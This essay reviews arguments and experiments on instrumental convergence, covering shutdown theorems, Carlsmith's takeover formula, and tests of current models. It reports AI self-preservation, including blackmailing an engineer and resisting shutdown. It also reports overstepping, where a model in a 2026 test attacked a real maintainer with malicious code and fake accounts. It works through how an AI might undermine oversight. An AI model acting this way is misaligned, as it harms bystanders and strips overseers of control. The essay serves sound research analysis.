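The proof requires that the agent learns a goal, that training picks this goal at random from those that fit the training, that rewards are never negative, and that the agent is patient. It also requires that the agent can't get back from the new situation to any state it saw in training. Negative rewards would matter because an agent that expected only losses would prefer shutdown. The random choice and the complete break with training matter more, because together they prevent anything the agent learned about interruption from affecting how it values shutdown in the new situation. A model trained on thousands of examples of accepting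 interruption might well accept it in unfamiliar settings too. *The Veto Variable* (2026) similarly criticises the result for replacing an idealisation about optimal behaviour with one about goals that fit the training. Krakovna and Kramar list these assumptions and ask for work on how likely they are to hold.

### Tarsney's random agents

The theorems so far also assume that the agent's goal is to maximise a discounted sum of rewards collected along the way. Tarsney wanted a result that applied to more goals and situations. In his framework, the agent moves through a decision tree, which branches at the agent's choices and at chance events, until it reaches a final outcome. The agent assigns a utility to every outcome and maximises expected utility. Each plan gives it a lottery, meaning a probability for each outcome, so its position at any point in the tree can be described by the set of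 lotteries it could still obtain.

Tarsney represents ignorance about an agent's goals with a "random agent", whose utilities are drawn at random under three conditions. The draw treats all outcomes alike, so relabelling them doesn't change how likely a pattern of utilities is. It can produce any range of utilities, and it almost never produces an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. Tarsney makes no other assumption about which patterns are more likely.

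He then distinguishes three strengths of instrumental convergence. Under weak convergence, a random agent is at least as likely to choose a higher-ranked position as a lower-ranked one. Under strict convergence, it is more likely to choose the higher-ranked position, and under absolute convergence, it is certain to. The result has to hold for every draw that meets the conditions. He tests four definitions of one position giving more power than another.

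| Notion of power | What A offers compared with B | Strongest convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery in B, and others besides | Strict |
| Interiority | Every lottery in B, and every slight variation on it | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | Every lottery in B after relabelling the outcomes, and others besides | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | Every lottery in B after relabelling the outcomes, and every slight variation on it | Strict |

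The first result holds because, under inclusion, an agent that chooses A can still do anything it could have done from B. It therefore never loses, and some agents gain because they prefer one of the extra lotteries to any in B. The second result holds because, under interiority, every agent can improve on its best lottery in B by choosing A and moving a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more.

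Tarsney uses these notions to recover parts of Bostrom's list. A dead agent has only one lottery left, which is whatever would happen without it. A living agent could get nearly the same lottery by doing nothing, so survival normally gives it more power. An agent that receives free information can ignore it, so information never shrinks its set of lotteries. Money and computing power come close to interiority if they help with every goal, which Tarsney regards as less plausible. Under interiority, an agent would accept some small risk of a bad outcome to reach the more powerful position.

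Relabelling outcomes weakens the prediction because it does not account for which outcomes the agent can affect. In Tarsney's example, going up gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for outcomes X, Y and Z. Going down gives a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping X and Y turns the lottery from going up into one of the two available from going down, so going down gives more power by permuted inclusion. But an agent goes up if it prefers X to Y and down if it prefers Y to X, so a randomly chosen agent is equally likely to do either, even though going down offers twice as many options.

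### Why no complete ranking of power exists

In real decisions, gaining one option usually means losing another, so inclusion and interiority seldom apply. Tarsney proves that no measure can give every position a power score such that random agents would tend towards the position with the higher score.

The proof needs only three outcomes. In one position, the agent can remove any one outcome, leaving the other two with a probability of 1/2 each. In another, it can raise any one outcome's probability to 3/5, leaving the other two at 1/5 each. Which position is better depends on how the agent's utilities are spread across the outcomes.

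| Agent | Utilities | Remove one outcome | Boost one outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily pleased | 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 4/5 |
| Hard to please | 1, 0, 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 |

The easily pleased agent dislikes only one outcome, so it removes that outcome and is sure to be satisfied. The hard-to-please agent likes only one outcome, so it prefers to boost that one. If the random draw nearly always produces easily pleased agents, nearly all of them choose removal, and if it nearly always produces hard-to-please agents, nearly all choose boosting. Both draws can treat the three outcomes exactly alike. A measure that gave either choice more power would therefore make the wrong prediction for one of the two populations, and a measure that scored them equally would wrongly imply that neither choice was more likely.

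An agent between these extremes might have utilities of 0, x and 1. Removal is worth (1 + x)/2 to it and boosting is worth (3 + x)/5, so it prefers removal when x is above 1/3. If each outcome's utility is an independent random number between 0 and 1, two-thirds of agents choose removal. Precise predictions are possible, but only if we already know roughly how the agent's utilities are distributed. Two AI systems with equally unfamiliar goals might want different kinds of power, one to guard against a few disasters and the other to secure a rare success.

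### Near-absolute power

Tarsney identifies absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, as an important exception. No expected-utility maximiser can do better. In the three-outcome example, it is worth 1 to both agents. The hard-to-please agent gains a great deal, since its best alternative was worth 3/5, while the easily pleased agent does equally well with removal. Perfect control is unrealistic, but expected utility changes smoothly with probability, so nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive.

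The prediction is therefore strong when such power is within reach, unless the agent already expects to do very well without it or would have to give up too much to try. Suppose a failed attempt leads to the agent's worst outcome, worth 0, and success is worth 1. The hard-to-please agent will try if its chance of success is above 60%. If its alternatives were worth only 0.05, it would try at any chance above 5%. If future AI systems have many rivals and even the strongest can't hope for anything like absolute power, Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may be of little help in predicting what they will do.

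An agent can also have absolute power in this sense without taking anything from anyone. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that each would accept any topping another suggested, so each of them can bring about any outcome. Once agents want different things and won't give way, one agent's power must come at least partly at another's expense, but Tarsney leaves it to others to work out when that makes disempowering them a convergent goal. He also sets aside agents that are averse to seeking power itself. The possibility of such agents would rule out absolute convergence, because their aversion could outweigh any benefit of seizing power. But if we know nothing about an agent's goals, it is no more likely to dislike power than to like it for its own sake.

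### Gallow's three biases

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also starts with random desires but finds much less convergence. His imaginary superintelligence, Sia, gives a value to every way the world might turn out. Each possible world has the same expected value, high and low values are equally likely, and how much Sia likes one world is independent of how much it likes any other. In a single choice between two actions, with no later choices, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. This holds even if one action would make Sia rich, because wealth is then just another feature of the world, which some agents like and others dislike.

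Biases appear once Sia has more than two options or a series of choices. Gallow finds three.

An action that leaves less to chance is more likely to be the best of several. If an action could lead to many different worlds, its expected value is an average over all of them, so it tends to be middling. An action with one certain result is more likely to be very good or very bad. If all the values come from the same bell-shaped distribution, the expected values of actions with one certain result are spread twice as widely as those of actions with four equally likely results. In one of Gallow's illustrations with three actions, Sia chooses them with probabilities of 38%, 33% and 29%.

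Suppose Sia will later choose between A and B, and changing its desires now would make it choose A. If it keeps its desires, it gets whichever it currently prefers. If it changes them, it gets A regardless. When the three possible results (keeping its desires and getting A, keeping them and getting B, or changing them and getting A) are equally likely to be the best, it keeps its desires two times in three. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute the broader idea behind this bias toward keeping desires, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require agents to preserve their goals.

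In another example, Sia is offered a different prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait. With many prizes to come, the first is unlikely to be its favourite, so Sia will probably keep its choices open by waiting. Shutdown was best in only 1 case in 100 for a similar reason.

None of these biases amounts to a general drive for survival, resources, better technology or greater intelligence. Gallow imagines offering Sia a choice between a round of Russian roulette and a safe option that ends the game. If it survives the round, it faces the same choice again. Roulette leads to more possible choices, so Sia is more likely to play than to stop, all else being equal. Improving its own intelligence may leave more to chance, since it can't foresee what it would do afterwards. And if its only goal is to fetch a quart of milk quickly, stopping to gather resources would slow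 it down.

The biases can also conflict. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow noted that plans for seeking power are more numerous because they lead to more choices, but that they also leave more to chance. He wrote that he had no idea which effect would be stronger in the case being discussed. Even a clear bias need not make an action likely. Hardly anyone asked to pick a number between one and a billion chooses 500,000,000, even though people choose it more often than 456,034.

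Much of the difference between Gallow and Tarsney comes from what they allow an agent to care about. Suppose an agent can have tea, or a free choice between tea and coffee. On Tarsney's approach, tea is the same outcome however the agent gets it, so no agent is worse off with the choice. Gallow allows the agent to place different values on tea it chose and tea it was given. This makes three outcomes (given tea, chosen tea and chosen coffee), and if each is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, a third of agents would rather not have the choice.

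Tarsney's approach fits an AI system better if the system cares only about a result, such as whether a program passes its tests. But developers also train systems to care about how they act, including whether they stay within their permissions and tell users the truth. A system with firm preferences of that kind could reject power even when power would get it the result.

### What is proved and what the proofs assume

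Within their models, these theorems show that having more options helps a wide range of agents, and that an agent with random goals will usually avoid a shutdown that ends all its options. The theorems don't rely on any trend in AI capabilities, so they give a reason for concern beyond extrapolation. The strength of that reason depends on how closely real systems match the theorems' assumptions.

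One assumption is that the agent maximises expected utility, or at least chooses in a way that follows its goal closely. Tarsney is sceptical of the common argument that any sufficiently optimised system must become an expected-utility maximiser. A second assumption is that we should treat the agent's goals as random. That is reasonable for someone who knows nothing about how the agent was made, but developers know a good deal about how they train their systems, and Tarsney offers no argument that real AI systems will have anything like random goals. He points out that even a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough reason to worry. But the mathematics can't establish that probability, because it depends on what training does to the system's goals.

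Like the informal argument about shutdown, the proofs are not specific to AI, since they hold whether the random agent is made of neurons or software. AI might differ in how much power it could realistically obtain. Few people or companies ever get a chance at near-absolute power, so Tarsney's strongest result rarely applies to them. Whether it would apply to an AI system depends on how far that system's abilities exceeded those of everyone trying to stop it. Forecasting that gap requires capability trends, which the theorems do not use.

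## From useful power to catastrophic power-seeking

An agent can find power useful and still never seize it. Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophe runs together three claims, each of which needs its own support:

- Usefulness: power would raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals.
- Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to seek power.
- Catastrophic pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to seek so much power that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

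Bostrom infers pursuit from usefulness, while several later writers define instrumental convergence as usefulness alone.

Thorstad uses money to show the difference. Money would help with many of his goals, and he does pursue it, since he hopes to receive his salary every month. But he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. He might occasionally bend these scruples, but he wouldn't abandon them for a large gain. Very few people go as far as seeking permanent control over humanity. Thorstad thinks this is partly because they would fail, but also because most people find the idea unappealing.

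Defenders often illustrate instrumental convergence with examples that support only the weaker claims. *Instrumental Convergence*, from If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book about superintelligence, compares AI systems to drivers, who have different destinations but almost all need to refuel. The comparison shows how the same resource can be useful for many goals, and even why agents with those goals would pursue it. But the argument for catastrophe also requires a reason to expect AI systems to steal resources, and the comparison doesn't provide one, since nearly all drivers pay for their fuel.

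### Whether an agent has to protect its goals

Even an agent with only one goal might not pursue everything that would help achieve it. Bostrom's list includes keeping one's final goals intact, which would give an agent a reason to resist retraining. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that a rational agent need not preserve its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The instrumental convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality, and they argue that an agent that drops a goal has not failed to take a means to any goal it still has.

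Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. She paints all day, doesn't press the button, and leaves the wall half-finished. According to Southan and colleagues, she was never means-irrational, because she worked towards the goal while she had it and stopped only after she had lost it.

The best reply comes from a critic in an online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, who also supplied this simplified version of the example. The critic argues that Marian errs when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then and knows she won't get one without pressing it. Southan and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They answer that the wall goes unpainted only after Marian has stopped caring, so she never fails at a goal while she has it. The critic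 responds that means-irrationality consists in not taking a necessary means, regardless of when the goal goes unmet.

The reply works for agents that judge the future by their present goals. Häggström's paperclip maximiser, for example, keeps its goal because switching would mean fewer paperclips. A machine that judged each day by the goal it had that day would have no such reason to keep its goal, and might prefer to switch to one that is very easy to achieve.

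The kind of machine developers will build depends on training. Southan agrees that keeping a goal usually makes an agent better at achieving it. He also finds it plausible that AI systems will guard their goals because developers build them to care about the future roughly as people do. But he argues that this reasoning relies on more assumptions than Omohundro and Bostrom wanted to make, since they meant their thesis to cover even very alien minds.

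### When taking over is worth it

Carlsmith has also come to think that people discuss instrumental convergence too vaguely, and he includes some of his own earlier work. In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith writes that it isn't enough to show that some part of an AI's motivation favours power. An attempt to take over has to compete with the best thing the AI could do instead. An earlier post of his, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, lists five quantities that affect the choice. If the AI maximises expected value, as he assumes for simplicity, it attempts a takeover when

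p(A − I) + (1 − p)F > B

Here p is the chance of success, and A is the value the AI places on the world after a successful takeover. I is how much it dislikes what it would have to do to take over, F is the value of a failed attempt, and B is the value of its best alternative. The table uses invented numbers, with A = 100 and F = 0.

| Situation | p | I | B | Value of attempt | Attempts takeover? |
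|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover is easy and the AI has no scruples | 99% | 0 | 90 | 99 | Yes |
| Takeover is uncertain | 50% | 0 | 90 | 50 | No |
| Takeover is easy but the AI dislikes the methods | 99% | 15 | 90 | 84 | No |
| Takeover is uncertain but the alternative is poor | 50% | 0 | 30 | 50 | Yes |

In every row, the AI would prefer controlling the world to its best alternative, so power is useful to it, but it tries to seize power in only two rows. If it valued a failed attempt at −100, because its developers would retrain or delete it, it would also decline to try in the last row.

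The formula applies only to an AI whose plans drive its behavior. Carlsmith points out that a language model may be able to write a good plan without using plans to choose its own actions, and that it may drop a plan halfway through, as people do with resolutions to go to the gym. The AI must also consider taking over as an option. A person asked to fetch coffee doesn't normally consider world conquest as a way to get it. Carlsmith still expects developers to build systems that plan and follow through, because such systems are useful.

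### What catastrophic pursuit requires

Trying to take power is worth more to an AI than the alternative only if its goals extend far enough into the future. An AI with five minutes to fetch the coffee gains nothing from conquering the world if that takes longer. There is good reason to expect goals that span several years, since customers will want AI systems to grow a business or manage a pension. But Carlsmith sees no strong argument that systems whose goals have no time limit would be commercially useful. He calls this a weak point in the classic case for AI risk, which often assumes that an AI will care about the whole future. Such a goal could still arise by accident, for example if training a model to be harmless gave it the aim of minimising harm for all time.

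Even a modest goal might be open-ended in practice. Bostrom imagined an AI that has to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world so that it can keep checking that it has succeeded. Carlsmith replies that this makes sense only if the AI gives up almost nothing by taking over. He describes someone who wants to spend the week with their family and make one paperclip. A month-long campaign of hacking and construction would make them slightly surer that they had made the paperclip, but they would probably stay at home.

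The AI must also care more about its goals than about the harm to people. *If Anyone Builds It* attributes the danger to indifference and doesn't require the AI to hate anyone. If an AI gave human interests no weight at all, even a small incentive would be enough for it to override them. But Thorstad's objection that no known training failure has produced anything so extreme applies here, so this condition is mostly assumed.

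Catastrophic power-seeking also requires that the AI's restraints be weak or that it find a way around them. Defenders argue for this by pointing to the nearest unblocked neighbour problem, where an AI with a firm rule against lying or killing may find a plan that does the same damage without meeting its own definition of either. Developers also can't make a system so cautious that it is useless. The argument is strongest when the AI has many routes to power, since a rule is then unlikely to block them all. If there are only two or three routes, a few firm rules might be enough. The rule-breaking observed in AI systems so far, such as cheating on coding tasks, has mostly been minor.

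The AI also needs a real chance of success. Much of the early literature assumed a single superintelligent system so far ahead that it could take over easily and in many different ways. Carlsmith finds this "disturbingly plausible" if capabilities rise very quickly, but not obvious. Developers would already have weaker AI systems, which could have spent months improving computer security and might be monitoring the new one. Rival companies might also have systems almost as strong. An AI that needed allies would have to share control with systems that had different goals, which lowers the value of winning. Nobody has observed an AI with anything like this ability, so the evidence that one could succeed consists of forecasts.

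Finally, the argument requires that AI systems gain power at people's expense. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales mostly assumes that AI systems will gain substantial power and asks whether human disempowerment would follow. An AI could gain power by earning money or inventing a technology with many uses, without taking control from anyone. Thorstad adds that the power in the theorems of Turner and colleagues is equally useful to an agent that wants to benefit humanity or save the whales. He also cites Gallow's suggestion that disempowering people might reduce an AI's options, because it would leave fewer agents to deal with.

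Thorstad thinks the theorems about shutdown don't fill this gap. If an AI were already trying to disempower humanity, its reason to avoid shutdown would help explain why people couldn't easily stop it, but it wouldn't explain why the AI would try in the first place, unless disempowering humanity were the only way to avoid shutdown.

### Conflict over the off switch

The best argument for rivalry concerns the power to correct an AI or turn it off, since people lose that power if the AI escapes it. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark argues that human oversight puts almost any goal at risk, because people might use it to cancel the goal. The argument applies to an agent that treats its goal as settled and sees no value in having its mistakes corrected. An agent unsure of its goal could prefer to keep oversight, because it would learn something useful from an instruction to stop.

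Clark's more surprising claim is that an AI's concern for human welfare wouldn't remove the conflict. An AI that wanted people to be well would have a strong reason not to kill them, but it might still try to keep its overseers from ever using their veto, for example by making itself indispensable or influencing what they believed. Suppose its goal is the total welfare of 8 billion people, and 1,000 overseers can stop it. If everyone started equally well off, reducing the welfare of all 1,000 to nothing would lower the total by only one part in 8 million. If removing the veto improved the AI's prospects by more than that, it would be worth doing.

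The calculation assumes a goal that adds up welfare and gives no weight to people's right to decide for themselves. A model that valued honesty towards its overseers for its own sake, or that expected them to catch its errors, would have a further reason not to resist oversight. Clark therefore gives a good reason to expect rivalry over oversight only from a particular kind of agent, and he accepts that nobody has established how common such agents are.

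People who argue about power-seeking usually assume that advanced AI systems will have world models, or internal representations of how the world works, that resemble ours. In *Will power-seeking AGIs harm human society?*, Wang (2025) questions this assumption. Without it, Wang argues, it is unclear whether these systems would seek the kinds of power people usually worry about, or any kind we would recognise. An AI whose world model had no role for money, for example, would have no reason to accumulate it.

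This objection weakens the prediction, but Wang recognises that it is not very reassuring, because a system with an unfamiliar model of the world might discover forms of power that nobody had thought to guard. Wang proposes that developers try to align both the world models and the values of AI systems with ours. The objection is weaker for language models, which learn about the world largely from what people have written. Any system that accurately predicted its own future would also have to represent the fact that people can switch it off.

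### Amodei's criticism

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei objects that pessimists mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for definitive proof. In the argument he criticises, developers train a model on many kinds of task, such as writing apps and designing drugs. Gaining power helps with most of them, so the model learns a general tendency to seek it and carries that tendency into the real world. Amodei replies that people who don't build AI systems underestimate how often tidy stories turn out to be wrong, especially stories about how behaviour will generalise from millions of training environments.

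He also thinks the argument relies on a hidden assumption that an AI will pursue one narrow goal and choose every action for its consequences. In his account, models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives and characters, or "personas", from human writing. Later training mostly selects among these, but it can also teach a model how to go about a task, so the model doesn't have to work out its methods from the goal alone.

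Amodei is still worried, for less theoretical reasons. AI systems already develop strange behaviours nobody intended. He expects some of these to be destructive, and some to be coherent and persistent, particularly as models learn to work on longer tasks. An AI might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction. It might decide that people deserve extermination because of how they treat animals, or conclude that it is playing a video game in which it has to defeat everyone else. Or it might have a power-hungry personality, as some people do. Amodei concludes that there is a real risk of catastrophe, though first principles don't show that it is inevitable or even probable.

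Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, calls the criticism a straw man. He argues that power is useful for any goal it doesn't directly contradict, whether an AI has one simple goal or many complicated ones. He quotes Yudkowsky's explanation that writers use a single goal because it makes the arithmetic easier. An AI that valued paperclips at 2 points each, staples at 3 and giant mechanical clocks at 1,000 would have as much use for factories as one that wanted only paperclips.

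Yudkowsky is right that the number of goals makes no difference by itself, but their content matters. An AI that also gave enough weight to people remaining in charge of their own future would refuse to seize the factories even though it wanted them. Similarly, Thorstad has many goals, and the ones about other people keep him from robbing banks.

Mowshowitz adds that an AI need not judge everything by consequences to want power. An AI that tried to be virtuous could see gaining power as good, and so could one that followed rules, as long as it stayed within them. This again supports the claims that power is useful and that AIs would pursue it, but the dispute is over whether the rules would prevent a catastrophe. His more serious disagreement with Amodei is about future models. He expects the psychological complexity of current models to fade as they become more capable, because it is a way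 of coping with limitations, and he thinks the same happens when people become very good at something. If so, the personas that Amodei finds in today's models are weak evidence about the systems that could take over. The comparison with human experts is thin support for this forecast, since a chess grandmaster who plays without sentiment may still be kind to the opponent.

Amodei's charge also doesn't apply to many people who take instrumental convergence seriously. Bostrom called power-seeking likely, not certain, and Carlsmith gave each premise a probability. The charge is fair against anyone who says advanced AI will inevitably destroy humanity.

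Instrumental convergence is still relevant under Amodei's alternative. In his examples, an AI that thinks it is playing a game and one that wants to avenge farm animals have very different motives, but both would find computing power, money and freedom from interference useful. Strange motives like these could supply the goals, and instrumental convergence would explain why such different goals might lead to similar conflicts with people.

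### A moderate chance across many systems

Defenders can make their case without claiming that any one system is likely to seek power. Suppose companies deploy 100 advanced AI systems, and each independently has a 1% chance of trying to take power from people on a large scale. The chance that at least one tries is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If one successful attempt is enough for a catastrophe, the risk can be serious even when 99% of systems are expected to behave well.

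Real systems wouldn't be independent. Amodei notes that companies use similar training methods and that most systems may derive from a few base models, so they could all fail in the same way. If all 100 shared every flaw, the chance of any attempt would fall back to 1%, but no trustworthy AI system would be left to help stop one. Amodei also worries that even a few faulty systems could use technologies that favour the attacker. Mowshowitz doubts that a balance of power would hold in any case. Human rivals are roughly equal in ability, can be in only one place at a time and eventually die, while an AI can run as many copies as it has hardware for.

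Replying to critics in *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne doubt that people could deter AI systems far more powerful than themselves. They also point out that they are considering the risk of a failure at any time over thousands of years. A constant risk of 0.1% a year gives a total risk of about 63% over a thousand years.

This is the strongest form of the case, and it removes the need for proof. But it still requires a probability for each system or each year, which instrumental convergence doesn't provide. If each of the 100 systems had a one-in-a-million chance of making an attempt, the chance of at least one attempt would be about one in 10,000, and the chance of a catastrophe would be lower still because an attempt could fail.

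Some of the remaining disagreement is about who should supply the figure. Harlan Stewart, whom Mowshowitz quotes, accuses AI companies of reversing the burden of proof by asking critics to show that a project will destroy the world, when developers should have to show that it won't. Thorstad wants an argument strong enough to match the attention that governments now give to existential risk. Stewart's principle may be the right one for deciding whether to build a dangerous system, but it can't be used to estimate how likely the system is to seek power.

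### Prediction or incentive

The argument does yield a prediction for one kind of system. If an AI plans well, cares about results years ahead and can easily take over by many routes, the restraints in Carlsmith's framework largely stop applying, because the AI is unlikely to fail and can probably find a route that breaks none of its rules. It would then choose to take over if it valued controlling the world even a little more than its best alternative. An AI whose goals gave enough weight to people keeping control would still decline.

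For other systems, Carlsmith writes that the case for expecting the incentives to favour a takeover is "much less clear". Clark makes the general point that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction". The usefulness of power gives the direction, since more control rarely makes a goal harder to reach. The magnitude depends on the other quantities in the formula, which no argument from goals in general can determine.

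Developers can change several of those quantities. Carlsmith compares the problem to ordinary crime, which societies reduce both by making it hard to get away with and by teaching children that it is wrong. Developers can likewise try to give an AI better motives, and they can lower its chance of success or make honest alternatives more attractive. Even an AI with imperfect values might then do better by cooperating, as long as it isn't powerful enough to take over easily.

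## Goal-directedness, self-preservation and power-seeking in tests of current models

Carlsmith's formula for when an AI would benefit from a takeover assumes that the AI ranks outcomes consistently and acts on the ranking. Researchers have tested language models for both traits. They have also put models in situations where avoiding shutdown or breaking rules would help with a task. These tests come closer to measuring the behaviour the convergence argument predicts.

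### Whether larger models have more consistent preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers presented each pair in both orders and repeated the question, which gave them a probability for each choice. They then looked for one set of utilities that would explain all of a model's answers. In their framework, each outcome has an average utility μ and a spread σ, and the probability of choosing outcome x over outcome y is

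P = Φ((μx − μy)/√(σx² + σy²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If both spreads are 1, the model picks x 76% of the time when the gap between the averages is 1, and 98% of the time when the gap is 3.

The larger the model, the better such utilities predicted its choices. Larger models were also less likely to have circular preferences, like those of the traveller in Omohundro's example. Choosing at random between each pair would produce a circle in a quarter of sets of three outcomes, but the rate in the largest models was below 1%.

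Some of these consistent preferences weren't ones a developer would have chosen. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

Another experiment, by Mazeika and colleagues, tested whether models value things as means to an end. It used 20 short scenarios, each with two starting points and two endings. One starting point might lead to the good ending 70% of the time and the other only 20%. A model that cares only about the endings, and values the good one at 1 and the bad one at 0, should value the starting points at 0.7 and 0.2. Larger models came closer to this pattern. The pattern disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, which suggests that the models had valued the starting points for where they were likely to lead.

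Models moderately favoured outcomes that would give an AI power without coercion, and this didn't change with scale. Most larger models strongly disliked outcomes that involved coercive power, although a few capable ones did not. Larger models were also more opposed to futures in which their own preferences had reversed, especially their strongest ones. This resembles the goal preservation on Bostrom's list, but Mazeika and colleagues point out that it doesn't show models resist retraining.

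Nearly all of this evidence consists of one-letter answers to hypothetical questions. One test instead used open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option they had ranked highest just over 60% of the time, so their rankings only partly predict what they say elsewhere.

### Whether failures look like the pursuit of a goal

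An agent with consistent preferences might still be bad at acting on them. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at this by asking what kind of mistakes models make. They divided a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a squared error of 4, all of it from bias. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 otherwise also has an average squared error of 4, but its average answer is correct, so all of its error comes from variance. The first model behaves as if it were aiming at the wrong target, while the second is inconsistent. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

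The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of open models on science questions, general knowledge, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. In every setting, the longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Even on the same question, long attempts were much less consistent than short ones, though about equally accurate, so the pattern isn't explained entirely by harder questions taking longer. Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time it was asked about being disconnected.

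Model size had less regular effects. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but their errors on the hardest questions were, if anything, less consistent. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, which means they learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

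Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But a model isn't necessarily getting more erratic when variance makes up a larger share of its error. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Model | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Share from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 9 | 3 | 12 | 25% |
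| Larger | 1 | 2 | 3 | 67% |

The larger model is better in both respects but is still more "incoherent". The risk from a long, harmful plan depends on whether the variance is low enough for the plan to work, and models are completing longer tasks in METR's tests, which suggests that variance has been falling.

The study also leaves out the errors that matter most to the risk argument, which arise when training rewards the wrong thing. Its tasks had correct answers, and Hägele and colleagues don't think the models' training had this flaw in any important way. They worry that where training does have it, the resulting errors would come to dominate as other errors shrink. One example would be reward-seeking, in which a model learns to please its grader.

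The two studies measured different things, which is why they seem to disagree about whether capable models are coherent. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over repeated answers, which removes much of the randomness that Hägele and colleagues set out to measure. Stable preferences can coexist with unpredictable behavior, as in a person who always wants to lose weight but eats erratically. The convergence argument requires both a stable preference and enough consistency to follow a plan. In the models of 2025, preferences became more stable with scale, but follow-through was least reliable on long tasks, where seeking power would have time to help.

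### Blackmail and shutdown in 2025

The best-known early test of self-preservation put Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company, where it read emails suggesting that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* reports that the model chose blackmail in 84% of runs, even when informed that its replacement would have similar values. According to Quartz's *Anthropic's AI model could resort to blackmail*, Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the model's only options were to blackmail the engineer or accept replacement.

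Instrumental convergence doesn't explain this result very well. An agent that wants to survive only to serve its goal has less to lose from being replaced if its successor will pursue much the same goal. The model may have valued its own survival directly, or it may have continued the story the way stories with an affair and a threatened machine usually go. The 84% figure is consistent with either explanation.

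Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit, ran a simpler experiment, which Thorstad discusses in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. A model counted as resisting if it managed to answer further problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

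Thorstad finds this unsurprising, because the models had been told to finish a task and had no reason to think the shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 2% in o3 and to zero in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 67% when they added that it should comply even if this interfered with its task, and to 2% only when they told it that shutdown had priority over "literally any other instruction".

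Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, suspected that the remaining resistance came from confusion. By Thorstad's account, when they also told three leading models exactly what complying would involve, resistance disappeared completely. It also disappeared when they explained that the models were being shut down to be wiped and replaced by a more capable system.

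That last result is the most informative because it separates confusion from self-preservation, which otherwise predict the same behavior. A model confused by conflicting instructions should comply once the conflict is resolved, while a model protecting itself should resist more when it learns that the shutdown is permanent. The models complied, which makes confusion the better explanation of most of what Schlatter and colleagues observed, though it doesn't show that no model has ever protected itself.

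### What Claude Mythos 5 did in July 2026

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether several advanced models could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The conditions were deliberately permissive, with internet access on and some safety filters off. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) adds that AISI hadn't told the models to stay off the internet. UK AISI's *Incident Report* found that in 10 of 122 runs, a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Nine of those ten were among the 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

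In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that it caused no real-world harm. In its reasoning, the model had called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. The institute tried to find out whether the model had made an honest mistake about what was real or was willing to attack strangers, which would be much more worrying.

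Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the run from just before the attack, with another AI model simulating the internet's responses. During long tasks, a model works partly from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers edited that summary to include up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

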